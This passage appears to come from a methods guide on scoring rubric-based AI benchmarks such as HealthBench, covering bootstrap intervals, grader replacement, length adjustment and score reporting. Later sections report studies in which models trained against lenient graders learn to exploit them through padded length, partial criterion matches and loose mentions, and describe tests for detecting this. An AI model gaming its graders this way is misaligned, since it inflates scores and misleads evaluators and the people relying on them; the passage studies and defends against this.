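This kind of resampling, known as the bootstrap, needs no formula for the correlation:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
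2. For each drawn task, keep everything that belongs to it: every model's answer, every criterion and every grader's verdict.
3. If the team corrects its scores, redraw the tasks in the calibration set in the same way and recalculate the correction.
4. Calculate the gap between the models.
5. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps is the interval.

Keeping the models together in each resample matters because a hard task lowers all their scores, and this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of rankings based on automated comparisons, applied the same resampled prompts to the model's judgements and to human votes. Two of its methods had prediction errors of 0.569 and 0.560, and both intervals extended down to about 0.53, so neither method looked clearly better. But the interval for their difference of 0.008 was entirely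 above zero, because both methods were evaluated on the same prompts in every draw.

Samples for expert labelling should be drawn in the same units. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of graders for measuring AI at work, samples whole tasks with all their ratings. Labelling one answer from each of 30 tasks gives a team more information than labelling 30 answers to the same task.

Bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks. In one of Arawjo's tests with 20 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only 88% of the time. For small benchmarks, Arawjo recommends other intervals, such as one based on the *t* distribution for continuous scores.

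Resampling tasks also misses the uncertainty from the choice of grader, because every draw reuses the same grader's verdicts. In Anand's data, intervals from resampled tasks alone were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. Two or three graders are too few to resample, so it is better to calculate the model-by-grader part from the variance formula and add it to the error. In the example with one grader and 1,000 tasks, that part makes up 4 of the 4.2.

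## Keeping scores comparable and hard to game

A benchmark score depends on the grader as well as the model being graded. When a company retires the model used as the grader, or a team switches to a cheaper one, every score can change even though the graded models stay the same. Scores can also rise because developers have learned, deliberately or not, what the grader rewards.

### The same models under another grader

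HealthBench has 5,000 questions, 1,000 of which form a hard subset. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader for the original benchmark. The Inspect Evals team reran several of the original models on its public reimplementation, with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, rerun | Hard subset, original | Hard subset, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 | – | – |
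| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.387 | 0.02 | 0.205 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.398 | 0.08 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.466 | 0.19 | 0.243 |
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.505 | – | – |

The reruns differed from the original runs in more than the grader. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were rerun on all 5,000 questions, but the other models were rerun on only 250 questions from each set. Google had also withdrawn the original version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the rerun used a later one. With 250 questions the standard errors are about 0.02, so chance could easily explain the small change for o1 on the full set. Chance is very unlikely to explain Claude's rise from 0.02 to 0.205, unless those 250 questions were much easier than the rest of the hard subset.

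The rerun raised most of the low scores and lowered the high ones. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, three of the models originally failed 8% to 12% of the time but failed 19% to 22% of the time in the rerun. A grader that makes more mistakes would produce this pattern, because errors in both directions pull high and low scores together. GPT-4o-mini does make more mistakes than some other graders. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), it disagreed with the majority verdict of three leading models on 17% of the criteria in another set of medical rubrics, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 8%.

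The six models kept their order on the full set, but o3's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrank from 0.25 to 0.12. Comparing scores across the two graders would be much more misleading. A new model that scored 0.20 on the hard subset with GPT-4o-mini as the grader would look ten times as good as Claude in the original table, even though the two perform about equally.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a better controlled test, because two graders judged the same answers. They used ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with 931 weighted yes-or-no criteria, to score three systems that search for sources and write reports.

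| System | Graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Graded by Gemini 3 Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.151 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.039 |

Both graders ranked the systems in the same order, but Gemini's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant with Claude as the grader (*p* = 0.003) and not with Gemini 3 Flash (*p* = 0.219). In the benchmark's original results, graded by the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's system led by 0.01. Gemini 3 Flash also graded some systems more leniently than others. If one team had graded Grok with Gemini 3 Flash and another had graded OpenAI's system with Claude, the two systems would have appeared tied at 0.62.

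The two graders disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. Changing the grader will therefore affect a benchmark more if its rubrics ask for a lot of analysis.

The direction of the change can differ too. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B scored gpt-oss-120b higher than GPT-4.1 had on the full HealthBench set but lower on the consensus criteria. The score rose by 11.6 points on the hard subset and 6.9 points on the full set, where the gain was larger than the 4.6 points OpenAI measured when it raised the same model's reasoning effort from low to high. They conclude that Gemma is more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on the 34 general ones, so no single constant can convert one grader's scores into the other's. Some of the shift may again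 be grading error, since models meet most of the consensus criteria and relatively few of the hard ones, but a constant would not correct that either.

### Replacing a retired grader

Converting old scores with a constant goes wrong in a hypothetical benchmark where half the criteria are about facts and half are about general qualities such as tone. The old grader was always right. The new one wrongly credits an answer with 30% of the facts it lacks and denies it credit for 10% of the qualities it has.

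| | Facts met | Qualities met | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 90% | 60 | 66 |
| Model B | 80% | 40% | 60 | 61 |

The average score has risen by 3.5 points. Subtracting 3.5 from both new scores gives 62.5 and 57.5, so two equally good models end up five points apart. Comparing the graders' verdicts separately for facts and qualities would have shown the cause.

A team can prepare for the change as follows:

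1. From the first day, keep every answer, every verdict and the grader's exact prompt. The old grader then doesn't have to be available when the new one takes over.
2. While the old grader is still running, have it mark a sample of answers twice. This shows how many of its verdicts change by chance.
3. Have the new grader mark the stored answers of every model in the current table, including the weak ones.
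4. Compare the old and new verdicts for each type of criterion and each model. Where the graders disagree much more than the old one disagreed with itself, ask experts to judge a sample and find out which grader was right.
5. Publish the old and new scores side by side for all the models that have both. Give later models only a new score.

The last step shows readers where the series breaks and which models the break favoured. It also allows that the new grader may be better and that the error was in the old scores.

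OpenAI did part of this in May 2026, when its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced a new implementation of HealthBench and recomputed scores for earlier models. The card warned that the recomputed scores might differ from those in older system cards, but it printed only the new ones, so readers have to look up the old scores themselves. Updating a grader also counts as replacing it, since the audit of essay grading found large changes in severity between versions of the same model.

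### Longer answers and higher scores

Scores can rise for the wrong reasons even when the grader stays fixed. The simplest way to gain points on many rubrics is to write more. OpenAI explains that a longer answer has more chances to satisfy positive criteria, and that developers can use length to raise scores without making answers safer or more useful. The problem is hard to correct because some long answers are better, since they contain more of what the user needs.

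OpenAI now adjusts its health scores for length, including those on HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of work by clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, it covers consultations, documentation and medical research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives the rate as 1.47 points for every 500 characters above or below 2,000:

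adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol had a raw score of 56.6, and its answers averaged 2,894 characters. That is 894 characters over the 2,000-character mark, so the deduction is 1.47 × 894/500 = 2.6 points, and the adjusted score is 54.0. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points by the same formula.

*InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the benchmark to compare models, adjusts each answer's score for length before averaging and clips only the final mean. Because the adjustment is linear, adjusting the average score by the average length gives the same result, as long as individual scores aren't clipped.

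Adjusting scores for answer length can change whether a new model appears worse than its predecessor. On the full HealthBench set, GPT-5.1 Instant had a raw score of 50.8 and its successor, GPT-5.3 Instant, had 47.9. The newer model's answers were about 500 characters shorter, and after the adjustment both models scored 49.6.

OpenAI's length adjustment subtracts 2.99 points per 500 characters for the full HealthBench set, 3.92 for the hard subset and 0.20 for the consensus criteria. OpenAI estimated these rates by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings, so they may not suit another company's models or answers much longer than the ones it tested. The adjustment also can't separate padding from useful detail, so if the extra text in longer answers was useful, models lose points they had earned.

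The choice of rate can determine whether a model appears to have improved. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied the rate of 1.47 from OpenAI's public code to the full HealthBench set. Their medical version of Apertus-70B had a raw score of 49.3, compared with 39.4 for the original model, but its answers averaged 5,061 characters instead of 3,250. The adjusted scores were 40.3 and 35.7, which left about half of the gain. With OpenAI's rate for the full set, 2.99, the scores would have been about 31.0 and 31.9, putting the medical version slightly below the original.

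Not every rubric rewards length. In Lin's experiment with examination papers, longer answers did not score higher when the graders had an official answer to compare them with. An official answer limits what can earn credit, whereas a list of 30 desirable points rewards a model for mentioning everything. Before borrowing a rate from another benchmark, a team should therefore measure the effect on its own by asking a few models for short, normal and long answers to the same tasks. Experts can then read some of the long answers that gained points and judge whether the extra text helped.

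### Training against a rubric

Rubrics are also used to train models through reinforcement learning. A model writes answers, a grader scores them with a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training on rubrics similar to a benchmark's teaches a model what such rubrics tend to reward, so a developer can raise its model's score without having the benchmark's tasks.

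Some developers use the benchmark itself to improve their models. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (Heo, Han and colleagues, 2026), which describes a medical model, lists several competitors' scores. Among the medical models, Cura 1T has the highest score on HealthBench Professional, 66.2. Its developers used feedback from HealthBench to refine its training data and choose between versions. The score may reflect real skill, but it is no longer comparable with the score of a model developed without the benchmark.

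Mahmoud and colleagues tested the effects of training for a long time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions with a rubric for each. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in one run, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded them in another. They repeated both runs with science questions. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on the training.

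Their main measure looks only at criteria that the training grader had just begun to mark as met:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. By the end of training, most of the new credit was for criteria that none of the panel's models considered met. The score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, while the panel's score levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% on the medical questions and between 19% and 28% on the science questions. Larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini.

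The wrongly credited criteria show how an answer could be written to exploit a grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each of 53,447 errors and sorted the descriptions into groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. For example, a grader might accept "ibuprofen can affect your digestion" as a warning about stomach bleeding. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both. Splitting criteria with several parts would therefore remove one common way to exploit any grader.

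A better grader solved only part of the problem. Strong graders preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's when they judged overall quality without a rubric. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less correct, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded including information, so the model learned to include more of it, and few criteria penalised the errors that came with it.

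HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as an outside check, revealed only the first of these problems. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to 0.316. But HealthBench is also a rubric benchmark and gives many points for completeness, so a rising score doesn't rule out the decline that graders noticed without a rubric. Those graders could also be wrong, and physicians would have to read the answers to settle which judgement was right.

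Length and training together can produce extreme results. Heo and colleagues trained a version of their medical model for 200 steps with each of two grading methods. In one run, the grader judged each criterion separately and the program added up the weighted verdicts. In the other, the grader saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score.

| | Separate verdicts | One overall score |
|---|---|---|
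| Positive criteria met in training | 89.6% | 72.9% |
| HealthBench Hard, raw | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional, raw | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.57 | 53.45 |

The model trained on separate verdicts had the higher raw score but the lower adjusted score, and its answers were about twice as long. At OpenAI's rate for the hard subset, a deduction of 52 points corresponds to answers of about 8,700 characters, or several pages. Heo and colleagues suggest that an overall score stops rising once more detail no longer impresses the grader, whereas with separate verdicts an answer earns credit for every extra criterion it meets.

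Neither 56 nor 4 is a believable summary of that model. The raw score ignores the effort of reading several pages, and the adjustment extends a straight line far beyond the usual answer length. The finished KMed-31B, which its developers trained with overall scores, still leads their comparison on HealthBench Hard with a raw score of 51.48, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 42.26. The developers acknowledge that the order changes after the length adjustment.

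### Telling improvement from gaming

A model's score on the rubrics used to train it can't show whether the model has improved, because training is bound to raise that score. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) therefore tests its trained model with two other graders, one from a different model family than the training grader. Both graders see the question and a reference answer but not the training rubric, and rate the overall quality of the model's answer from 1 to 10.

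*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training grader with a stronger grader from another family every 20 training steps. If the training grader is more lenient by a fixed amount, the gap between their scores stays constant. A widening gap suggests that the model is learning to satisfy the training grader in particular. Benchmark teams can apply this to successive versions of a company's model. If the gap between two graders is 3 points for the first version, 5 for the second and 9 for the third, the latest gains need a closer look. The gap could also widen because the graders differ more on better answers, so the team should check whether it also grows for other companies' models of similar quality.

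*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a grader and tracks how models learn to exploit them during training. A benchmark team can run a similar test on a small scale by adding confident filler, a loose mention of each topic, or praise for the question to existing answers. If the score rises, the grader or the rubric needs fixing before developers find the same weakness.

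Keeping some tasks and their criteria private makes it harder to train a model on them directly. Private tasks don't counter habits a model has learned from similar public rubrics, such as covering every conceivable point. The benchmark also needs criteria that penalise errors and irrelevant material, and an occasional comparison of responses by experts who don't see the rubric.

### What a report of a score must state

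A score is of little use to another team unless it is reported with the grader, settings and number of runs. When Heo and colleagues compared their model with other medical models, they had to copy several scores from developers' reports. These reports used different graders, settings and numbers of runs, and often didn't state them. Readers can't tell how much of a five-point gap between such scores comes from the models and how much from the way they were tested.

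A report should therefore include at least the following:

| What to state | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The model's exact version, reasoning effort, length limit and number of runs | The same model can score several points higher at a higher reasoning effort |
| The grader's exact version, prompt and settings, and how the program treats failed calls and abstentions | A different grader can change the score by more than the gap between models |
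| The tasks and the version of the rubrics | A result on 250 tasks may differ from one on 5,000, and teams revise criteria |
| The weights, penalties, caps and the point at which the program clips scores | Readers can recalculate the score with other choices |
| The raw score, the average length, and the rate of any length adjustment | Readers can see how much of a gain comes from longer answers |
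| Agreement with experts for each type of criterion, and any correction based on it | A grader may be accurate on facts and poor on analysis |
| The interval, and whether it covers the choice of tasks, graders or both | An interval based on tasks alone is usually too narrow |
| Whether the developer used the benchmark, similar rubrics or the same grader in training | A score on a training target is weaker evidence of skill |
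| Who built the benchmark, and whether the grader and any graded model come from the same company | Readers can look for favouritism |

The developer may be the only one who knows about the training, so an outside team that can't find out should write "unknown" in that row. The Decoder points out that OpenAI built HealthBench Professional and tests its own models on it. OpenAI also released the benchmark openly, so others can repeat the test.

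For a hypothetical benchmark, the main result might read: "Model X (version of 3 October, high effort, one run) scored 61.2 raw and 58.6 after a deduction of 1.2 points per 500 characters above 2,000. Its answers averaged 3,100 characters. The 95% interval for the raw score is 57.9 to 64.5, including uncertainty from both tasks and graders. We don't know whether the model was trained on similar rubrics." The remaining details can go in an appendix with the answers and verdicts, so that another team can regrade the answers when the original grader is no longer available.
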